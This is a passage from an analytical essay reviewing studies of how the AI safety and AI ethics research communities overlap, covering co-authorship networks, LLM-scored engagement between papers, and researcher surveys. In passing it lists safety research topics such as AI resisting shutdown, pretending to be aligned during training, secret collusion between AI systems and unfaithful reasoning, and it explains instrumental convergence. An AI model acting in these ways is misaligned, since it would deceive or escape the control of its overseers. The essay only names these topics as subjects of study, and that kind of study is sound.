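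Roytburg and Miller published the counts needed to calculate the Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient. For example, the safety group has 2,874 + 609 = 3,483 papers and the ethics group has 2,959 + 609 = 3,568, with 609 papers in both groups. For papers, the Jaccard index is 609/6,442, or 9.5%, and the overlap coefficient is 609/3,483, or 17.5%.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Jaccard index | Overlap coefficient |
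|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 9.5% | 17.5% |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 18.3% | 34.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 51.0% | 69.9% |

People can use the same dataset to argue that the fields barely overlap, by quoting the first row, or that they have half their people in common, by quoting the last.

The rows differ because a person with only one paper can be mixed only if that paper is mixed. Of the 16,126 people with one paper, 9.1% are mixed, almost the same as the share of papers that are mixed. A person with several papers can also be mixed by writing one paper of each kind.

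Some of the 51% is probably an accident of the method, because each additional paper is another chance to match a keyword by accident. The safety list includes the words "testing" and "validation", so a paper about racial bias in a medical program could count as mixed because it describes testing the program. If no researcher ever changed fields, and 9.5% of papers matched a keyword from the wrong list by accident, 18% of authors with two papers would be mixed, and 39% of authors with five. Accidents alone would produce the 51% only if the typical repeat author had about seven papers in the dataset, which seems unlikely. If instead each paper's label were random, in the proportions of the first row, 59% of authors with two papers would be mixed, and more of those with three. Researchers specialise more than that, but many do seem to have worked on both sides.

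The last row is the most useful for judging whether the same people do both kinds of work, since we can learn little about a career from one paper. However, it leaves out 78% of the authors, including most newcomers. It includes 1,233 people who worked only on safety and 1,003 who worked only on ethics, so the two groups share some members but each also has its own.

### Homophily and the mixed authors

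Roytburg and Miller built a network of authors with at least two papers each, and linked those who had written a paper together. They measured the network's homophily, which is the share of collaborations between people in the same group.

A homophily figure means little without a comparison. In a company where 90% of the staff are engineers, 82% of randomly chosen pairs share a profession, even if nobody cares about professions at all. Researchers therefore use a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what a measurement would be by chance. Roytburg and Miller used two:

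- Label shuffling keeps every link where it is and deals the labels "safety" and "ethics" out again at random.
- Rewiring keeps the number of links each author has but changes whom the links lead to.

The choice of comparison can change the result. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) tested whether computer scientists favour co-authors of their own race or gender, using a null model that held each person's number of links fixed. It found strong homophily among White, East Asian and Indian researchers. Its result for gender was negative, unlike those of some earlier studies, possibly because of how it controlled for the network's structure.

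Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same community. The share was 73.5% among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. Random mixing would put the overall share at about half, so the preference for collaborating within one's own community is large, and it was statistically significant under both of the study's null models.

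The overall figure is higher than both group figures because each link between the groups is counted in both groups' rates but only once in the overall rate. Suppose there are 277 links within safety, 214 within ethics and 100 between the two. The safety rate is then 277/377, or 73.5%, the ethics rate is 214/314, or 68.2%, and the overall rate is 491/591, or 83.1%. The same calculation reproduces all ten overall figures in the study's homophily table to within a tenth of a percentage point.

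This calculation allows for only two categories, although mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller never explain how they handled mixed authors, and the appendix to the December 2025 version has a heading for homophily with nothing under it. Assuming that the links come only from the 6,442 filtered papers, they must have put each mixed author on one side or the other, presumably the side that most of the author's keywords came from. If they had left mixed authors out, there would be no links between the groups and homophily would be 100%, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would contain neither kind of keyword and so wouldn't be among the filtered papers.

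If so, their description of the figure is wrong. They write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but many of these authors have published on both. The figure supports only the weaker claim that people who lean towards one field mostly write with people who lean the same way.

Even the weaker statement is somewhat overstated, because the labels come from the same papers as the links. Suppose three people write a paper on jailbreaking together, and each chooses the topic of their only other paper by tossing a coin. None of them can be labelled a pure ethics author, and all three already lean towards safety, so their links will tend to count as homophily even though they have no lasting preference. Race and gender don't have this problem, since writing a paper with someone doesn't change either. Neither of the two null models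 corrects for the shared source of labels and links. A better test would shuffle the topics among the papers, recalculate every author's label and use the result as the baseline for the observed homophily. The observed homophily would probably still be well above that baseline, given how many authors stayed on one side, but by less than the gap between 83% and a half suggests.

A second network, which avoids part of the difficulty, links papers that share an author. Homophily falls to 71.2% overall, compared with roughly half by chance, and to 46.5% for links that involve a safety paper. A safety paper's link is therefore slightly more likely to lead to an ethics paper than to another safety paper. Roytburg and Miller attribute these connections to the "crucial, yet sparse" work of a few bridging individuals, but their table has 2,328 mixed authors with at least two papers, which is not obviously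 sparse.

### Steps between researchers

Two people who have never written together may still share a co-author. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben has written with Chen, then Ana and Chen are two steps apart. The shortest path between two researchers is the smallest number of such steps, and short paths are a rough guide to how easily an introduction or an idea could travel. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs lie within a given number of steps of each other:

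| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Shuffling the labels gives an expected 21.5% of cross-group pairs within five steps of each other, compared with the actual 16.9%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it fits with the homophily result.

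However, the gap between the two groups is small. At both five and seven steps, ethics researchers are harder to reach from each other than from safety researchers, the opposite of what we would expect if AI ethics were a closed community. Perhaps the field is more scattered because it includes lawyers and philosophers, who tend to write alone or in pairs. Roytburg and Miller compared the cross-group figure with the average of the two within-group figures, which hides how far apart ethics researchers are from each other. Even by that comparison, the difference at seven steps was one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

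Roytburg and Miller also measured distances weighted by repeated collaboration, so that two people with four joint papers count as closer than two people with one. On this scale, 80% of pairs of safety researchers were within a distance of 6.0, while covering the same share of cross-group pairs required a longer distance. They call the average distances "superficially similar" and base their argument on the shape of the distributions.

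### The bridges between the groups

Roytburg and Miller infer that exchange between the two fields is extremely fragile because it depends on very few authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and the top 5%, about 228 people, lie on 88.1%. (The abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.)

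If the same researchers were divided into two groups at random, nearly the same few people would connect them. With shuffled labels, the top 1% of authors lie on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. The real figures are only 5.1 and 1.7 percentage points higher, so the reliance on a few connecting authors doesn't show a rift between the two communities.

The differences from the rewired network are larger, at 38.3% for the top 1% and 77.0% for the top 5%. So real co-authorship depends more on hubs than a random network with the same number of links per person does. But rewiring changes the whole network, including the links inside each field, so this result reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general, not the border between safety and ethics.

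The evidence for fragility is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 authors with the most links, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so the removal probably deleted nearly all of them, and the share also fell to zero in both null models. The results for the top 5% are more informative. When 200 authors were removed, the top 5%'s share fell from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% after rewiring. Roytburg and Miller describe a drop that "far outpaces" the null models, but the share fell slightly less in the real network than with shuffled labels, and much less than after rewiring.

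A separate study found the same dependence on a few people within AI safety alone. For *What holds AI safety together*, a group of social science PhD students collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that practitioners consider canonical. These papers had 1,815 authors, over 95% of whom belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often connected others. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Dependence on a few connectors is therefore poor evidence of a split between two communities, since it also occurs within a field that no one describes as split.

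The shape of these networks depends heavily on which papers are included. When the students asked readers what was missing, one commenter pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection, and that adding the output of similar programmes might bring the total to 400 or 500. Another noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone.

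### Whether "schism" is the right word

The version Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026, like the earlier one, describes a "growing" schism. They report the number of papers for each year but pool all six years when they measure separation, so their results don't show growth. A 51% share of mixed authors also doesn't look much like a schism, which usually means that a body has split into two with no members in common. "Specialisation" or "clustering" would describe their findings better. Still, cross-group pairs are much less connected than chance predicts, so researchers' preference for their own side is probably real even after allowing for the problems with the labels.

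All of this concerns AI safety as Roytburg and Miller define it, which is much broader than AGI safety. Their instructions to the language model included, as an example of a safety paper, a method for making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content. Christiano would have called that an application of alignment. Such confusion is hard to avoid because of the vocabulary. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) shows that researchers use "alignment" for at least three aims: getting a system to do its task reliably, preventing it from making society worse, and stopping a future system from taking over.

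Silva and Oduro reclassified 4,317 of the same papers using a narrower definition of safety that centres on highly capable systems, misuse and loss of control. They confirmed 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. They moved about a third of the original safety papers to a class for the reliability of narrow or deployed models, another third to general machine learning, and 9.6% to ethics. This means that Roytburg and Miller largely measured the distance between one part of near-term application safety and another. It doesn't show that they made mistakes, because the two teams mostly disagreed about definitions.

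AGI safety in the narrow sense may be further from AI ethics than Silva and Oduro's figures suggest. They found 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and only 63 appeared at the three specialist ethics conferences. Nearly all of the rest appeared at the large machine-learning and language-processing conferences, as did 65.8% of ethics papers. But presenting at the same conference is a fairly weak form of contact when there are 5,000 other papers.

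Conference papers are also a poor place to look for the researchers most distinctively on the AGI safety side. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling untrusted systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that the field seldom studies the catastrophes it warns about. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that much of this work never goes to a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the latest safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out because nobody has reviewed them and many later reappear as conference papers, which would count them twice. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that someone who publishes only on the Alignment Forum isn't in the network. Adding such people would probably lower the share of mixed authors.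 Adding researchers who work on cars, weapons and labour markets, whose specialist conferences are also absent, could raise or lower it.

Joint authorship is a demanding test of overlap, and the imaginary car engineers and their AGI safety counterparts would fail it. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, "not necessarily a complete lack of intellectual cross-pollination". They chose co-authorship over citations because a citation can mean almost anything, from deep reliance to courtesy. That is a fair reason, but their study doesn't test whether AGI safety researchers know near-term work and can build on it, which was the second of the commenter's three wishes.

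Citation studies might help, but the recent ones cover only one of the two communities. *Whose fairness?* (2026) compared how often 692 papers on AI bias were cited overall with how often they were cited by other papers in the collection. Work on fairness in recommender systems was rarely cited outside the collection. This slightly weakens Casper's hope of drawing lessons from recommender systems, though he didn't have fairness in mind. Papers on general fairness relied heavily on the field's own foundational work. Northeastern University's *Network and semantics analysis of the AI ethics field* is a plan to map both co-authorship and citations, using papers from philosophy and the humanities as well as preprints. Neither project aims to count how often AGI safety papers cite near-term work, the number most relevant to the second wish.

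## What the papers of each field say about the other

Researchers can use or criticise each other's work without ever writing a paper together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assessed how 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers treat the other field. They found that 95.4% of the papers neither discuss the other field's positions in any depth nor connect its concerns with their own. On this measure the fields look even further apart than in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network. Yet many of these papers address problems that the other field also studies.

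### Four modes and two scores

The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT (942 papers) and AIES (833). For the safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started from their earlier review and added work by individual researchers and by 35 mostly well-known laboratories and institutes. These include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, which work on AGI safety, but also Meta, Google Research and a robotics laboratory at Princeton. The collection ends in July 2025.

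Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of treating the other field:

- Radical confrontation is an attempt to discredit it.
- Disengagement is a refusal to deal with the substance of its positions.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means pursuing separate agendas side by side and acknowledging the other field only rhetorically.
- Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements openly while looking for work that both fields could do together.

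They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, read the 3,536 papers whose full text was available and give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A passing citation earns a 2, and a paper mainly about the other field earns a 4. The integration score measures how far the paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that stays within its own field's framing earns a 1, and one that builds a definition, method or policy proposal to serve both fields earns a 4. The combination of scores determines the mode:

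| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Confrontational papers are rare in both fields, making up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. Bridging papers outnumber them overall, though not among the ethics papers. The bridging papers include two of the proposals that preceded the 2022 exchange, one by Prunkl and Whittlestone and the other by Stix and Maas.

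Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. About 440 ethics papers and 710 safety papers do, but at most 71 of those ethics papers and 92 of those safety papers go beyond disengagement, so contact is usually a citation or a sentence in the introduction. Safety researchers mention ethics research more often than ethics researchers mention safety. This is mildly encouraging for the second of the commenter's three wishes, that AGI safety researchers should know near-term work, though a mention doesn't show that anyone has built on that work.

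### What silence can and cannot show

The scores can't show whether anyone chose to ignore the other field, although the word "disengagement" suggests a choice. A statistician who proposes a better test for biased lending has no particular reason to mention deceptive superintelligence, but the paper still counts as disengaged.

The 95.4% figure also lacks a baseline. Roytburg and Miller could compare their network with randomised versions of it, but nobody has measured how often papers in two ordinary neighbouring specialities, such as robotics and language processing, discuss each other's priorities. The rate might well be about 5%, since most research papers report a result and don't discuss how their field relates to another.

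More importantly, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the scoring model that using the other field's concepts, methods or topics is not engagement, and that overlap in topics alone should score 1. An AGI safety group that borrowed a formula from a car manufacturer's camera program would therefore count as disengaged unless it also discussed the engineers' views or treated both groups' concerns as connected. But the second wish is for this kind of borrowing.

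The study also measured overlap in topics. One author labeled every paper from its title and abstract, in random order, using up to three topics from a combined list for both fields. Of the labels given to disengaged ethics papers, 17% came from the safety list, and of those given to disengaged safety papers, 28% came from the ethics list. People in the two fields are evidently working on some of the same problems without saying so, or perhaps without knowing it.

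"Compartmentalised coexistence" is a misleading name for a similar reason. Some of the papers in this group combine ideas from both fields without discussing the debate about the fields themselves. One describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who argued that developers shouldn't be the only people deciding how a language model behaves. They had members of the public deliberate about the rules and used the results to align a model. Another, by Ehyaei and colleagues, combines robustness, fairness and causality in a single measure. Such papers may give researchers more to build on than a bridging paper that explains why the two sides should talk.

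### What both fields study

Interpretability is among the most prominent topics the two fields share, but they often use it for different purposes. Ethics researchers study explanations for people affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. Safety researchers more often try to trace the computation inside a model so that they can monitor or control it. A list of changes for the loan applicant wouldn't reveal whether a model was deceiving its makers, so the two groups could borrow somewhat less from each other than the shared label suggests.

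The fields are closer on whether tests measure what they are meant to measure, and papers in both raise the same objection to different instruments. In ethics, Eriksson and colleagues criticize many benchmarks for never clearly defining what they test. In safety, Levinstein and Herrmann warn that probes meant to detect truth may instead detect some other property of a sentence, such as whether it contains a negation. In each field, about three-quarters of the papers outside the disengaged group discuss how much evidence is needed to support a claim of safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the largest opportunity for bridging the fields in a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

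Both fields also study how machines should learn human values. A safety researcher might infer a person's goals from behaviour, or train a model on human ratings of its answers. An ethics researcher might ask whose preferences to collect and what to do when they conflict. The two kinds of work fit together fairly naturally, since anyone using a method for learning preferences must also decide whose preferences it should learn.

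Researchers in both fields worry that countries are failing to coordinate on governance. Ethics papers tend to discuss who is liable when a system causes harm, while safety papers more often discuss how to keep the system reliable. When developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run or modify the model. Safety researchers mostly worry about misuse, while some ethics researchers worry about who could afford access if the weights stayed private. The two fields could share an interest in public oversight but mostly don't. Among the bridging papers, 13 of the 38 on the safety side discuss it, compared with 1 of the 21 on the ethics side.

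Other topics belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers regularly study the management of workers by algorithms, data collection without consent, unequal effects of climate change, and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision. Only safety researchers regularly study outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, secret collusion between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer.

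The topics most specific to AGI safety are a small part of the safety corpus. The annotator used the label for self-improving systems 37 times, for resistance to shutdown 34 times, and for models that pretend to be aligned during training 33 times. The annotator used the most common safety label 282 times, for poor modelling choices, which are a problem in every area of machine learning.

The language of the two fields is also converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned each abstract into a list of numbers $x$ that represents its meaning, and compared papers by cosine similarity:

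$$\text{similarity}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers has risen over the years, mostly because safety papers have become more like the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that part of the rise may be because researchers in both fields now use the same AI tools to help write their papers.

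### Values are shared more than robustness

Papers that discuss or join the two fields are mostly about which values AI systems should serve and how society should govern those systems. About 38% of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group discuss a mismatch between human values and a system's values. Technical papers on making models robust almost never bring the fields together.

People who write about both fields tend to name a harm and discuss who should be responsible for it, while the people who build remedies mostly stay within their own field. For example, discrimination appears as a risk in 42–50% of the papers in each of the three rarer modes, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But methods for measuring or reducing unfairness appear in only 18–25% of them, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. The gap is wider for methods that make systems more transparent, which appear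 in 19% of disengaged papers but in only two of the 59 bridging papers.

Nearly all of these differences point the same way, but none is individually statistically significant once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of comparisons. The scoring rules also explain some of the pattern. Under the model's instructions, combining a fairness measure with a robustness technique doesn't count as integration unless the paper treats the two as concerns of different fields, and showing that a fragile system leads to discrimination isn't enough either. Technical papers are much less likely than policy papers to say which field each of their concerns belongs to. "Almost never integrated" is therefore partly a consequence of the definition, and finding technical overlap requires looking at the methods themselves.

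The two fields have different technical interests. In the annotations, the ethics list's labels for fairness methods appear 1,795 times, while its labels for robustness and reliability methods appear 67 times. The safety list's robustness labels appear 944 times.

Ignoring the other field's technical work can also cause harm. Weidinger and colleagues observed that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model's predictions more biased against marginalised groups. Ghazi and colleagues proved that learning a model that is both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A team that improves one safeguard may weaken another and not notice unless someone tests both.

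### How far to trust the counts

People checked the model's scores on 272 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two raters will sometimes agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases the raters agree on and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters each call 95% of papers disengaged, they would agree on 90.5% of papers by chance alone, so actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

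Kappa was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the authors read the model's reasons and reviewed the scores. The higher figures are hard to interpret because people lean towards the first plausible answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) warns that reviewers may therefore confirm a model's label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The initial figures are the better guide to how clear the categories are.

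Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used language models to find bias against homeless people, notes that a model can agree moderately well with human raters while consistently finding too many or too few cases. If the model here wrongly moved 1% of the disengaged papers into another mode, that would be 34 papers, more than the whole confrontational group. Language models also have particular trouble with rare categories, according to *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025).

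The main result, that most papers don't discuss the other field, would hold even if the model had mislabelled many papers. If half of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group didn't belong there, disengagement would rise to 97.7%. If the model had missed as many such papers as it found, disengagement would still be about 91%. The exact split between 59 bridging and 32 confrontational papers is not reliable. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes a replication of 37 labelling tasks in which a few rewordings of the prompt could make any result statistically significant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published their prompts and data, so somebody could test how much the smaller counts change with different wording.

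The choice of safety papers matters too. Several organisations on the list, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, write about policy, where both fields' concerns come up naturally. Including them may be one reason the safety side has more bridging papers than the ethics side. The corpus leaves out online forums, so it contains neither Christiano's post nor Casper's reply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", an emerging effort to bring social science into safety research, because its meaning is still unclear. They call it a natural candidate for bridging, so leaving it out probably lowers the count of bridging papers.

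### How much safety research is about current systems

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), the review that supplied the core of the safety corpus, challenged the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked by citations to 11 influential works, then read the candidates and kept 383.

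They sorted these papers into eight groups by the kind of risk addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training images that cause a classifier to fail. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included papers on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and the few papers directly about existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test a concrete remedy, and concludes that AI safety is the latest branch of an engineering tradition that includes aviation and nuclear power.

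The review shows that much peer-reviewed work labeled as safety concerns ordinary failures of existing technology. But the search terms made this result likely. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so a search for it will find many papers about making classifiers tolerate bad data, written by people unfamiliar with alignment. The search also ended in November 2023 and omitted forums and most preprints, where AGI safety researchers do much of their writing. On the other hand, the review excluded papers too specific to one application to offer general lessons, which must have removed some near-term work. The review is better evidence about how broadly researchers use the word "safety" than about what AGI safety researchers do.

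Newer counts also find a great deal of work on current harms. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the total, up from about 600 in 2022. The most common topics were false or misleading information and discrimination or hate speech. Only 10 of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. The paper didn't include loss of control among the topics it compared, so its figures can't show how much of the research is about AGI.

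Research on "current systems" can mean studying how a model is used or only testing it in a laboratory. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and largely left bias to the universities. A keyword search for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion found them in only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The search will have missed some relevant papers, but the true shares are probably still small.

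So safety researchers often study today's models but much less often study what happens when people use them. Christiano's position in 2022 fits this pattern. He wanted to test alignment ideas on existing models but left decisions about their use to others. Because of this pattern, a rising number of papers on current models doesn't by itself fulfil the first wish, that many people work on safety in current applications.

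### The case for leaving the communities apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have doubts about uniting the communities, or their worldviews, partly for the practical reason that the two have different priorities and funders. They also think that some of the disagreements are about values, and that a healthy field may need to preserve these rather than settle for a false consensus.

The less friendly modes also have uses. Disengagement lets researchers get on with technical work and protects their funding from political quarrels. Coexistence lets groups form a coalition without first agreeing on what they believe. Even confrontation can reveal whose evidence people treat as authoritative and whose they ignore. Each mode also has drawbacks. The most relevant to the second wish is duplication, when one field rediscovers a tool the other already has.

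This argument is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed papers, and they leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to study whether the communities could or should merge. They also expect work on shared problems to bring some of the people together in time. For example, a joint account of what evaluations prove would probably need authors from both fields, so it may be hard for the fields to keep working on the same problems without some people belonging to both.

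## Mutual respect in surveys, interviews and public disputes

The commenter's first wish included mutual respect between the communities. Published papers are a weak test of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 32 confrontational papers among 3,536, but people say things on social media, or to their students, that they wouldn't put in a paper.

Respect has at least three parts, and each can exist without the others. One is treating the other group's people fairly, by describing their views accurately and not assuming bad motives. Another is agreeing that the problems they study are real. A third is accepting their standards of evidence, so that their kind of research can change your mind. A safety researcher might be fair to a colleague who interviews rejected loan applicants, agree that biased lending does harm, and still think that a dozen interviews prove nothing.

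### Whether each group grants that the other's problems are real

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded (about 10%) rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, and their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, we could always turn it off, and talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

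About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%), and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions about catastrophic risks, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a risk can deserve attention even if people who warn about it exaggerate it. But the overlap means that the 77% figure shows less agreement with AGI safety researchers than it seems to.

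Field also found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and it is why Bowman's pi-calculating machine would resist shutdown. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with such ideas than from disagreement with them, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the concept and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also gave each participant a short text, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article for comparison. None of the texts clearly changed opinions, though participants spent only a few minutes reading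 them.

About 9% of the participants were safety researchers. The published percentages suggest that 86 people answered the question about careers, which would make eight safety researchers, but the group's average ratings are consistent only with seven. Seven people are enough to show a very large difference, such as their average of 1.57 for "catastrophic risks are overstated" compared with 3.27 for academics, because one person changing their answer could move the group's average by at most 0.57. They are too few to show a small difference, such as 2.14 against 2.29 on whether safety work wastes time. Most of them also came from the fellowship programme where Field did the research, so they may not be typical.

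The larger limitation is that Field compared safety researchers with AI researchers in general. The survey had no category for AI ethics and no statement about discrimination, so it can't show whether each community respects the problems the other works on.

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 32 were mainly technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or similar fields. Participants rated the likelihood and severity of several risks, including biased decisions, the erosion of human skills, and human extinction. They rated both biased decisions and extinction as high risks, and the disciplines hardly differed on severity. Governance researchers stood out only in expecting the harms sooner.

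The study by Bo and colleagues is the best evidence that people in the two fields accept that each other's problems are real, but it probably overstates the agreement. It recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and someone who despises the other field is unlikely to attend a conference named for both. "Technical" and "sociotechnical" also match "safety" and "ethics" only roughly, because a technical researcher may work on fairness.

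In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also asked a larger panel about both present and future harms. The 272 experts, including specialists in AI ethics, answered over three rounds and could see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. For each of 24 risks, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. With sensible precautions, the averages for dangerous capabilities, inequality and environmental harm all stayed above 10%. But experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues didn't separate the answers by community. The averages could therefore combine two groups that each worry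 mostly about their own subject.

### Standards of evidence

Bo and colleagues found a clearer difference over evidence. They asked how useful it would be to study each risk with people, for example by testing a safeguard on users, and without them, for example with an automated benchmark. For serious present-day risks, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points higher than those without. The preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, at about 0.4 points.

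Both groups' preference for studying people shrank by a further 0.33 points when the harm lay in the future. This is reasonable, since researchers can't observe how people are affected by a harm that hasn't happened, such as human extinction. So the two groups may disagree about evidence partly because they study different problems, and a researcher who switched problems might also change methods.

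In interviews with 17 of the researchers, one technical researcher suggested that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale don't see how much they could learn from ten people. But not all the complaints were aimed at another group. A technical researcher called scoring systems from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary", and a governance researcher thought existing trials of how people use AI were badly designed.

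Researchers rated lack of time (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4) and lack of funding (2.3) as greater obstacles to studies with people than doubts about their usefulness (1.2), so the shortage of such studies is not by itself a sign of contempt. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people that would have cost $300,000. However, Bo and colleagues all do research with people, and they acknowledge that sceptics of such research were probably less likely to volunteer.

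### How people say they are treated

Technical researchers in the survey collaborated across disciplines less than other respondents, and some interviewees described pressure not to. One student with sociotechnical interests planned to work them into a PhD that an uninterested adviser would see as ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Both described pressure from their own community, which could discourage cooperation even if the other community were welcoming.

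Some AGI safety researchers criticise their own community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, that included a question about the community's mistakes. Eight of the experts thought the community was too insular. Two of the eight said that many safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power because they considered extinction infinitely more important. One of the two, Adam Gleave, pointed out that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is also a good test of alignment methods.

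The deep learning researcher who called the community cliquey in a comment on Casper's post had come to AI safety through effective altruism, so was not a hostile outsider. They thought the dismissive atmosphere made some people give up on AI safety, and suspected that constantly questioning the value of near-term work puts others off. This is one person's impression, but it matches what Casper had heard from sympathetic outsiders.

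In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the AI safety community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, choose a job on the advice of people in the group, and then learn about safety from forum posts by the same circle. At each step the student meets people who already think the problem is urgent, and may take their agreement for independent confirmation.

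Learning mostly from people who share one's beliefs is a reason to look for outside criticism, but it doesn't show that the AI safety community is wrong, because medical students learn this way too. Independence also has advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, and the other interviews also mostly concern the safety side, so we can't tell from this evidence which community treats the other worse.

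### The public dispute

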